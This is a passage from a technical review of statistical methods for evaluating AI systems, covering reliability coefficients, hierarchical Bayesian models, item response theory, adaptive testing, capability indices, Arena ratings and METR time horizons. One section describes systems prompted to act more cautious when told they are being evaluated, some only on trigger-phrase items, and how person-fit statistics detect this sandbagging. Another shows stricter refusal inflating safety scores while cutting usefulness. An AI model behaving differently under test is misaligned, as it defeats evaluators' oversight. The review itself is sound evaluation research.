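| LLMs | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| LLM and item combined | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Harnesses | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Harness and item combined | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| LLM and harness combined | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |

Item difficulty is the largest source of variation, but it cancels out when comparing LLMs on the same items. Effects specific to a particular pairing of LLM and item are about as large as the general differences between LLMs, so a statistical model that omitted them would seriously understate the uncertainty in results from repeated trials.

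Hardy and colleagues use these variances to calculate a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the candidates. For ranking LLMs on one benchmark it is

reliability = L / (L + I/n + H/h + R/(n × h))

where L is the variance between LLMs, I the variance from combinations of LLM and item, H the variance from combinations of LLM and harness, and R the remaining randomness. There are n items and h harnesses. Adding items shrinks the terms with I and R but leaves H/h unchanged, so a larger benchmark cannot make up for a single harness.

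Estimated reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks for ranking combinations of LLM and harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the LLMs themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar items would raise the reliability of the LLM rankings by at most 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

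These projections are only as reliable as the variances they use, and the interval for harnesses in the table is very wide. Eleven of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a harness is good or its benchmark happens to suit it. Hardy and colleagues warn that a prior can produce an estimate in such cases but can't replace the missing comparisons.

They also tested the model against four other agent benchmarks. Ranking LLMs by their estimated effects agreed better with those benchmarks than ranking them by average score did, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 compared with 0.46. (Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.) This is better evidence than a narrow interval, because the model could have failed the test. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 LLMs, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

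### HiBayES and its three examples

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate HiBayES with three analyses. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated pass rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Intervals of 1.96 ordinary standard errors on either side of the average are practically the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the model's intervals, but this is misleading because it compares one standard error with a 95% interval.

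They also object that pooling all the answers gives too much weight to reasoning, which has more questions. The pooled average would be about 78%, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains. But this difference comes from the choice of estimand, and an evaluator who wants the domains to count equally can average 47% and 84% without a hierarchical model.

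The second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each with 257 to 3,498 questions. Conventional t-tests showed that GPT-4o was better on the coding benchmark DS-1000 and the reading benchmark BoolQ, and the hierarchical model suggested the same differences. Partial pooling hardly changes the estimates when benchmarks have this many questions.

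The third analysis is a better argument for modelling. Four LLMs attempted each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, ten times. Two of them did so at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, an LLM passed either every trial or none. Luettgau and colleagues compared a binomial model, in which trials succeed independently at the predicted pass rate, with a beta-binomial model, in which the pass rate itself can deviate from the prediction. The beta-binomial model had the better WAIC, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. In that model, more reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of task difficulty, and o1's on all but the hardest tasks.

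They also present the WAIC comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the best-scoring model did better than one without an effort term. However, the model without the effort term was also binomial rather than beta-binomial, so the two models differed in two ways. A beta-binomial model without the effort term would have been a fairer comparison. The estimated effects of effort are more direct evidence.

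Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. None of the three examples tests this. The GAIA analysis had only ten trials per task at each setting, but 11,650 trials in total. The claim is plausible when an evaluation with few data belongs to a larger family of similar evaluations, because partial pooling can use data from the others. It can't be true of 15 isolated results, where the only other source of information is the prior. UK AISI's announcement, *HiBayES*, lists smaller datasets as a practical benefit but doesn't say how much smaller. The developers intend evaluators to use the software after exploring the data and proposing candidate models.

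### The comparison with the cluster bootstrap

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, examines small amounts of data. It compares hierarchical Bayesian models from the HiBayES package with three simpler methods: ordinary intervals, a bootstrap that resamples items, and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. The study found that the first two, which ignore the grouping, gave biased estimates that could make systems look different when they weren't.

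The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data. The hierarchical models were also less biased on question-and-answer benchmarks.

Resampling can only reuse the observed results, which is why the intervals after a perfect score had zero width. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning-effort settings with 30 items, therefore reports raw counts for rare outcomes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an imaginary group to the data before resampling, to stabilize the intervals when samples are small and rates are extreme. The imaginary group acts much like a weak prior.

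The fourfold difference measures stability, though, not accuracy. A strong prior also makes estimates stable, because it keeps them close to the same value whatever the data. For example, a method that always answered "no effect" would give the same estimate however much data it had. A coverage test like Arawjo's, on small samples with a known true effect, would measure accuracy.

### When the assumptions decide the answer

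The first HiBayES example shows how much a prior can matter. Its prior for the spread between domains is half-normal with scale 0.1 in log-odds. This prior gives only about a 2% chance that two domains differ by more than 10 points, but the real gap between coding and reasoning was 37 points. The estimates still came out right because there were thousands of questions, enough data to outweigh the prior.

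With few questions, a narrow prior can almost erase the differences between domains. Suppose a system passes 9 of 10 coding questions and 4 of 10 reasoning questions. With a prior scale of 0.1, the model would shrink this 50-point gap to about 1 point. With a scale of 1, it would keep roughly half the gap. Evaluators can detect the problem before any testing with a prior predictive check, because the simulated domains look almost identical, or afterwards by refitting with a wider prior. Hardy and colleagues used a much wider prior, with a scale of 2.5, which gives the data more influence but produces wide intervals where there are few groups.

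Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems' performance as equivalent if one system's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. A system that passes 160 of 200 items has an interval of about 74% to 85%, and one that passes 16 of 20 has an interval of about 58% to 92%. Under this rule, the two systems are equivalent, although the second could be 15 points worse. It is safer to calculate the interval for the difference and check whether it lies within a margin that the evaluator chose in advance.

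A wrong assumption about the distribution of effects is harder to detect. In the partial-pooling example, suppose the topic with 2 passes out of 5 is a programming language the system handles poorly, with a true pass rate of 40%. With a spread of 10 points between topics, the model estimates a pass rate of 70%, with a 95% credible interval from 49% to 87%. The Wilson interval from the five results alone is much wider, from 12% to 77%, but it contains the true value. Partial pooling reduces the average error over many topics if their rates follow the assumed distribution. It does badly on a topic unlike the others, which may be the one a safety evaluator most wants to find.

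A posterior predictive check would probably miss this. Under the assumed distribution, a topic with five items has two or fewer passes about one time in twelve, so one such result among a dozen topics is unremarkable. If the system passed 20 of 50 items on the topic, the check would expose the problem, because a result that low would occur only about one time in 400.

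## Can a system's ability be separated from the difficulty of the questions?

The simplest mixed model predicts whether a system passes an item from one effect for the system and one for the item. Psychometricians have used nearly the same equation to score human exams for decades, as part of a family of models called item response theory (IRT). In IRT, the system's effect is its ability, and the item's effect with the sign reversed is its difficulty. The aim is to estimate ability in a way that doesn't depend on which items the system attempted.

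### One parameter or two

The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model, is

P(pass) = logistic(ability − difficulty)

where the logistic function converts log-odds back into a probability. A system passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty.

This equation can make the comparison that simple averages could not, in which A passes 80% of one set of items and B passes 60% of a harder set. Suppose every item has a difficulty of 0 in the first set and 1.5 in the second. The 1.5 would follow, for example, if other systems that pass 80% of the first set pass 47% of the second. A's 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so its ability is 1.39. B's 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so its ability is 0.41 + 1.5, or 1.91. B is therefore the stronger system and would pass about 87% of the first set.

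Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this situation with eight security products and six types of attack. One weak product faced only easy attacks, one strong product faced mostly hard ones, and a third of the product-attack combinations were missing overall. The ranking by average score had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true order (1 means identical rankings), while an IRT model recovered the order perfectly. In another simulation, where every system attempted every task, both methods recovered the true order perfectly. Kang generated the results from the same equation that the IRT model uses, with hundreds of trials per combination, so this is the best case for IRT.

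Kang's model was the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which also gives each item a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = logistic(a × (ability − difficulty))

Discrimination (a) measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5, a system with ability 0 passes 32% of the time and one with ability 1 passes 68%. If the discrimination is 0.3 instead, the figures are 46% and 54%, so the item barely distinguishes the two systems.

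A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing, to account for lucky guesses, and a four-parameter model also adds a maximum, to account for slips by strong systems. In the largest comparison on safety tests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight. The extra parameters of the three- and four-parameter models improved the fit on at most one. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) tested IRT models on results withheld from the fit and attributed a significant part of their predictive power to item difficulty rather than to the systems' abilities.

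### Fitting the parameters

The evaluator starts with a table of passes and failures. For any values of the abilities, difficulties and discriminations, the 2PL gives the probability of each result in the table. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the software searches for the values that maximize it.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, alternate between updating the abilities with the item parameters fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities fixed, until the estimates settle. They caution that the result may not be the best solution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used another common method, marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that abilities follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it while estimating the item parameters. The software then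 estimates each system's ability with the item parameters fixed.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the discriminations. Evaluators therefore have to fix the scale, often by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the systems in the fit, so the same system would get a lower number in a stronger group. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) lists this dependence on the population of systems as a limitation of IRT. Evaluators can reduce the problem by scoring later systems with the item parameters from an earlier fit, provided the items work the same way for those systems.

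The standard models also assume that a single ability explains performance on all the items. If a benchmark mixes chemistry and law, a system that is good at one and poor at the other has no single correct position on the scale. Multidimensional IRT models allow several abilities, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes one dimension as the default in most applications.

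The other assumption is local independence, which means that once we know a system's ability and the item parameters, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Grouped items, such as several questions about one reading passage, can violate this assumption and make the intervals for ability too narrow. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* warns that the assumption may be more problematic for some AI benchmarks.

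### Equal scores, different abilities

Under the 1PL, two systems that pass the same number of items on the same test always get the same ability estimate. Under the 2PL, their estimates can differ, because each estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items the system passed.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0. Fifty have a discrimination of 1.5 and fifty have a discrimination of 0.3. Systems C and D both pass 60 items:

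| | Passed, a = 1.5 | Passed, a = 0.3 | Sum of discriminations | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 66 | 0.80 |
| D | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 48 | 0.10 |

The standard error of the gap is about 0.29, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.70. Vidal gave a real example in a conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), comparing Claude Opus 4.1, which answered 245 of 337 questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 247. Vidal's IRT estimates put Gemini almost one standard deviation ahead.

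But the example with C and D also shows a weakness. Given their estimated abilities, C should pass about 28 of the items with low discrimination and D about 25, but C passed 20 and D passed 35. Those items may measure a second ability at which D is better. If so, the 2PL gives them little weight because they disagree with most of the information in the test, and C's lead on the single scale hides a trade-off. An evaluator who finds a large gap in ability between systems with equal scores should check which items cause it. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that readers can easily misinterpret such estimates if the evaluator doesn't say that ability means something different from accuracy.

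### How much one item contributes

Fisher information measures how much a result on one item narrows down a system's ability. An item is useful if the chance of passing changes quickly with ability, and less useful if the result is noisy. In the 2PL, the slope of the chance of passing is aP(1 − P) and the variance of a single result is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. The information is the squared slope divided by the variance, which gives

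information = a² × P × (1 − P)

For a system with an ability of 1, three items give the following results:

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 0.490 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 54% | 0.022 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 99% | 0.024 |

The first item carries about 22 times as much information as the second. The third has the same discrimination as the first but is so easy for this system that we learn almost nothing from a pass.

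If local independence holds, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ten items like the first give a standard error of 0.45. An evaluator would need about 220 items like the second to get the same standard error.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) plots this total across the range of ability. For benchmarks whose items were nearly identical in difficulty and discrimination, the total was low and flat. The paper uses this to explain why IRT did not always improve on traditional methods for predicting how LLM performance grows with scale. If all items are about equally informative, weighting and selecting them gains little.

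### Short and adaptive tests

When items do differ, evaluators can drop the uninformative ones. An early example for LLMs was *tinyBenchmarks* by Maia Polo and colleagues in 2024. It groups items with similar patterns of passes and failures among earlier systems, tests a new system on representative items from each group, and uses an IRT model to help predict its results on the rest. Kang credits it with reproducing full-benchmark rankings from as few as 100 items.

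A computerized adaptive test selects each item using the system's earlier answers. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the system's ability, calculates the information each remaining item would provide at that ability, and gives the most informative one next. A strong system soon gets mostly hard items and a weak one mostly easy items. The 2025 paper *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* argues for replacing fixed test sets with this approach because fixed sets are expensive, contain faulty items, and can leak into training data.

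Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested both approaches. They fitted the 2PL and chose the items using a random 75% of their systems, then predicted the full-benchmark scores of the other 25%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew the same number of items at random from each benchmark and predicted scores from them in the same way. On three of the safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Using about ten items shortened these benchmarks by 97–99%.

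However, ten random items save just as much. IRT contributes only the lower error, and that advantage shrinks as the test grows. At 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The adaptive test kept its lead longer on a combined score over all eight benchmarks, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Random selection probably catches up because a random sample represents the whole benchmark, while the most informative items are a biased sample of it. Adding items reduces the noise in both kinds of test but does not remove that bias.

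The held-out systems also came from the same pool as the ones used to choose the items. Evaluators usually want to test a newer, stronger system, which is harder. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?*. They found that methods based on earlier systems' results can lose their advantage when the new system is much better, and that random sampling can then remain competitive. They also concluded that no single share of items is safe to remove from every benchmark. A subset can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

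Adaptive tests have practical drawbacks too. Each item depends on the previous result, so the evaluator can't run all the items at once, and different systems get different items. Ling and colleagues note that researchers still often have to run full benchmarks to compare their results with leaderboards and earlier work. Short tests are more useful during development, when a team wants to check many versions of a system and can confirm the important results later.

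### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The same study has the most detailed results on what IRT can do beyond shortening tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per item from up to 192 chat systems, from small open LLMs to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The eight benchmarks contain 5,255 items, and 5,067 remained after the researchers removed those with no valid answers or with the same result for all systems. A "correct" answer is the one the benchmark rewards. This is usually a refusal on five benchmarks of harmful requests, but it is a helpful answer on OR-Bench-Hard, which has harmless requests that look harmful.

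Fitting a separate 2PL to each benchmark gave every system eight abilities. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among the eight. They used the 134 systems that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance between the systems' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks that define them:

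| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Systems that did well on HarmBench tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of about −0.7). A system that refuses more of everything therefore scores higher on several benchmarks and lower on one, so its average safety score can rise while it becomes less useful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. A one-factor model fitted poorly by every measure the researchers used, which is good evidence against a single safety score.

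The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. One version of a standard test for the number of factors favoured two, and the researchers say they can't clearly decide between two and three. Part of what AdvBench and Health-ORSC share in the third factor could also be their grading method, since they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade answers by searching for set phrases.

The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors, together using under 2% of the items. Compared with the errors of random tests of the same length, the errors of these tests were about 24% lower for refusal strictness, 15% lower for truthfulness and 3% lower for contextual harm.

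### Systems that behave differently under test

An IRT model also predicts which items a system should pass at its estimated ability. A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely the pattern is. Examiners have used them to look for cheating and careless answers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on sandbagging. The term normally means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, but here a prompt told the system that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, so it appeared safer than usual. Depending on the prompt, the system was to be cautious on every item, only on the type of harm where it was weakest, or only on items containing a trigger phrase. The researchers used 196 HarmBench items and set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of systems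 that had no such prompt. This false-positive rate was a policy choice, and a stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

| Where the system was more cautious | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest type of harm | 90% |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Person-fit works badly in the last case because a system that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary system with higher ability. To catch it, the auditor needs an earlier estimate of the system's ability. Comparing the result of a 40-item test with that estimate caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of cases of every kind. If the auditor acts whenever either check flags a system, the false-positive rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

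At a 10% false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when sandbagging is rare. If five of 100 audited systems were selectively cautious, person-fit would flag four or five of them along with about ten honest systems, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a closer look at a flagged system, but not an accusation. The researchers also warn that systems trained to deceive evaluators may be harder to catch than systems following a prompt.

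A related check compares a system's individual answers with stored ones to find out whether a company has changed the system behind an online service. One test used new answers from 16 services on 500 items each. Two of the services appeared to run the same system, which left 14 distinct systems, and the check matched 13 of them to the right stored answers. The matching itself needs only item-level data from an earlier date, not an IRT model.

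### Finding faulty items

NIST suggested using difficulty estimates to find questions with wrong answer keys, but a question can also have a high difficulty estimate because it is sound and hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, separate the two cases by checking how results change with ability. Stronger systems are more likely than weaker ones to match the key on a hard but sound question, and less likely to match it when the key is wrong.

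They tested 114 systems on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They first estimated the systems' abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking. Then they fitted each item twice with the four-parameter model, once assuming that a very strong system would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. The better the second fit compared with the first, the more suspicious the item. In one example, the key ranked a sound list of etiquette advice below a text claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

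GPT-5.4, combining the judgements of several strong systems, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. The method that flagged these items also relies on strong systems disagreeing with the answer key, so it can share the same mistakes as GPT-5.4's labels. A mistake common to all strong systems would count as a fault in the benchmark. The 95% figure is therefore a good reason to send those items to human experts, but not to correct the answer keys automatically.

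A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best systems disagreed with the key, came close, with 91.5% on the same measure. The IRT method did better further down the list, which would help an evaluator with time to review several hundred items. It also revealed that Skywork-Reward V2, which scores other systems' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar systems. Land and Bikel say that the benchmark may have leaked into the system's training data or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

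### Too few systems

All these uses need accurate item parameters. Exam boards can estimate them from thousands of people, but AI evaluators usually have many more items than systems. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this imbalance matters. The study simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using three common IRT models with item parameters and ability distributions derived from six widely used LLM benchmarks. It compared four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood; Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random-walk method that HiBayES also uses; variational inference, which replaces the random walks with a faster approximation; and a neural network.

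Jiang and colleagues tested estimators on results generated from IRT models. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The estimators that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few systems or the systems' abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI, where abilities can form clusters. Because the results were generated from IRT models, these failures can occur even when results follow an IRT equation.

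Estimates of an item's discrimination can mislead when they come from a small group of systems. If the five best of ten systems pass an item and the other five fail it, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination grows, so the best estimate is infinite. Even if every result were a coin toss, the ten systems would split perfectly by ability, at some point in the ranking, about 0.9% of the time. A benchmark with 5,000 such items would have about 44 that looked like perfect discriminators, and an evaluator building a short test would pick those.

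The main remedy is regularization, which uses priors to pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how well it worked by splitting their systems into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of it remained in the other:

| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
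|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The improvement from using priors is large, but the remaining loss still matters because information depends on the square of discrimination. For a system whose ability matches an item's difficulty, an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides 46% of the expected information. Without priors, the item keeps 28% of its discrimination and provides 8% of the expected information. An evaluator who relies on the original estimates will therefore overestimate a short test's precision. It is safer to measure the test's error on systems that were not used to choose the items, as the safety study did.

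Regularization can also fail with very few systems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a 2PL to 15 systems, with a penalty on extreme discriminations. The discriminations stayed reasonable, but the fit never converged, and the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. The penalty applied only to the discriminations, so the other parameters became extreme instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on ability and both item parameters, and had over ten times as many systems. Even their safety study falls just short of the traditional recommendation, cited in the 2026 paper, of at least 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL.

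More trials per system don't make up for the shortage of systems because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, they reduce the noise in each system's results but don't add independent systems. Closely related systems also add less information than the same number of independent ones. The safety study's 192 systems include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, many of them versions of the same LLMs. Land and Bikel dealt with this problem by excluding systems whose results were too similar to those of others.

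How much it matters that few systems were tested depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a neural-network estimator to assess the quality of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, and reported serious shortcomings. But they estimated several parameters for each item from the results of only 12 systems. The smaller benchmarks they built agreed better with human preferences, which suggests that their estimates are informative on the whole, though the parameters of any single item deserve much less confidence.

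The 1PL is less demanding, since it has only one parameter per item. It converged on the 15 systems where the 2PL had failed, and ranked them in the same order as before. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted the 1PL to repeated trials from 12 systems, then refitted it with each system left out in turn. The difficulty estimates remained stable, so no single system determined the result. But any two of those fits share at least ten systems, so they would probably agree even if the 12 were unrepresentative. A harder test would be to fit the model to six of the systems and compare the difficulties with those from the other six.

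## What do the models behind capability indices and time horizons assume?

Newspapers, forecasters and AI companies quote numbers that come from explicit statistical models. Three of the best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ratings on Arena leaderboards, and the "time horizons" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each is a parameter of a logistic curve, much like the curves in item response theory. The Epoch index compares a system with a whole benchmark, Arena ratings compare it with a rival system, and time horizons compare it with the time a person needs for a task.

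### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, so an old system and a new one may have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put systems and benchmarks on a single scale with the equation

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the two-parameter IRT model with a benchmark in place of the item and an average score in place of a pass or fail. The research organisation Epoch AI produces its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by applying the method to continuously updated data and expressing the results in different units.

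The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. When the same systems have taken two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. To ensure enough of this overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every system with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors, with a mild penalty on large values.

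As in IRT, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65. The equation predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it would predict 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 62 on the invented benchmark, so gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare without a model of this kind.

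Ho and colleagues set the error bar for each system by shifting its estimated capability until the fitting error rises by 5%. A long bar means that the scores only loosely constrain the estimate. The bars are not confidence intervals, because the 5% threshold is a convention and the bars have no stated coverage. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because few systems do well on them yet.

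Using average scores also has a drawback, because a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count twice even though no answers had changed. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks have no data on individual questions, and they regard a version based on such data as a promising next step.

They also say that no single number can capture a system's capabilities. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model explains 81% of the variance on average. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude systems tend to do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini systems do better than predicted on GeoBench. The 81% was calculated on the same scores used to fit the model, and predicting withheld scores would be a harder test.

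Ho and colleagues ran one test of that kind, against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the systems that had both scores, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is encouraging, although two measures that both rise with release date would correlate to some extent anyway.

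### When is a rise in the index an acceleration?

A scale can rank AI systems as long as a higher number means a more capable system, but a claim that progress has sped up also requires a unit at the top of the scale to represent as much progress as a unit at the bottom.

Ho and colleagues found that the best model's capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, a factor of 1.95. Their detection method also gave false alarms an average of 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration, so they recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

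More data can reduce the noise that causes the false alarms, but it can't settle whether the units are equal, because that depends on the curve. If we stretched the upper half of the scale, every ranking would stay the same but the trend would bend upwards. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter, using six systems that were tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit difference on MMLU corresponds to 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro if both scores are in log-odds, and to 1.98 if both are logarithms of the percentage. The spacing between systems therefore stays roughly the same under the first transformation and roughly doubles under the second.

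METR used an index of this general kind when it examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the plausible range for the real acceleration at 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the improvement. METR's range is wider at both ends, as it should be if it allows for doubts about the index as well as noise in the scores.

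### Arena ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

On an Arena-style leaderboard, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the better one. There is no answer key and no fixed set of items. The usual way to turn the votes into a ranking is the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B)

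The Bradley-Terry model, which estimates ratings from head-to-head results, has the same form as the one-parameter IRT model, with the opponent taking the place of the item. A win against a strong system counts for more than a win against a weak one, just as a pass on a hard item counts for more than a pass on an easy one. Two systems that never met can still be rated on the same scale if they faced some of the same opponents.

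Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A leads B by 100 points, the model predicts that A wins 64% of the votes between them. If B also leads C by 100 points, the model predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if no user ever compared them. As in IRT, only differences are meaningful, so a rating alone does not show how often a system answers correctly.

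If A and B meet 1,000 times and A wins 640 votes, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(1,000 × 0.64 × 0.36) = 0.066, or 11 rating points. The 95% interval for A's lead is therefore 78 to 122 points. The interval narrows with more votes, and a popular leaderboard can collect many.

That interval assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same chance of a win for A. The model also makes a stronger assumption, that a single strength describes each system for all prompts and all voters. Suppose A wins 80% of the votes on programming prompts and 40% on writing prompts. If a quarter of the prompts are about programming, A and B tie. If that share rises to half, A wins 60% and leads by 70 points, although neither system has changed. Costa says Chatbot Arena measures perceived comparative usefulness under a changing population of prompts. An analyst can fit separate strengths for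 programming and writing, or add a term for answer length, but these additions can account only for differences recorded in the data.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure takes difficulty from people. The 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system should succeed half the time. It doesn't describe how long a system can work alone, since systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster than people do. The equation is

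P(success) = logistic(slope × (log of the horizon − log of the task's human time))

METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions describes a dataset of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. Skilled people took between a second and more than 20 hours to complete them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times or, if there are none, a researcher's estimate. No task is longer than 30 hours. Each system typically gets eight trials per task. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

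METR bases task lengths on how long people take, so it can fit each system separately, and adding a new system doesn't change the horizons of the old ones. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, in the same way for every system. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for this difficulty. METR also fits a slope for each system, whereas IRT fits one for each item.

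METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within families, then trials within tasks. The intervals therefore account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

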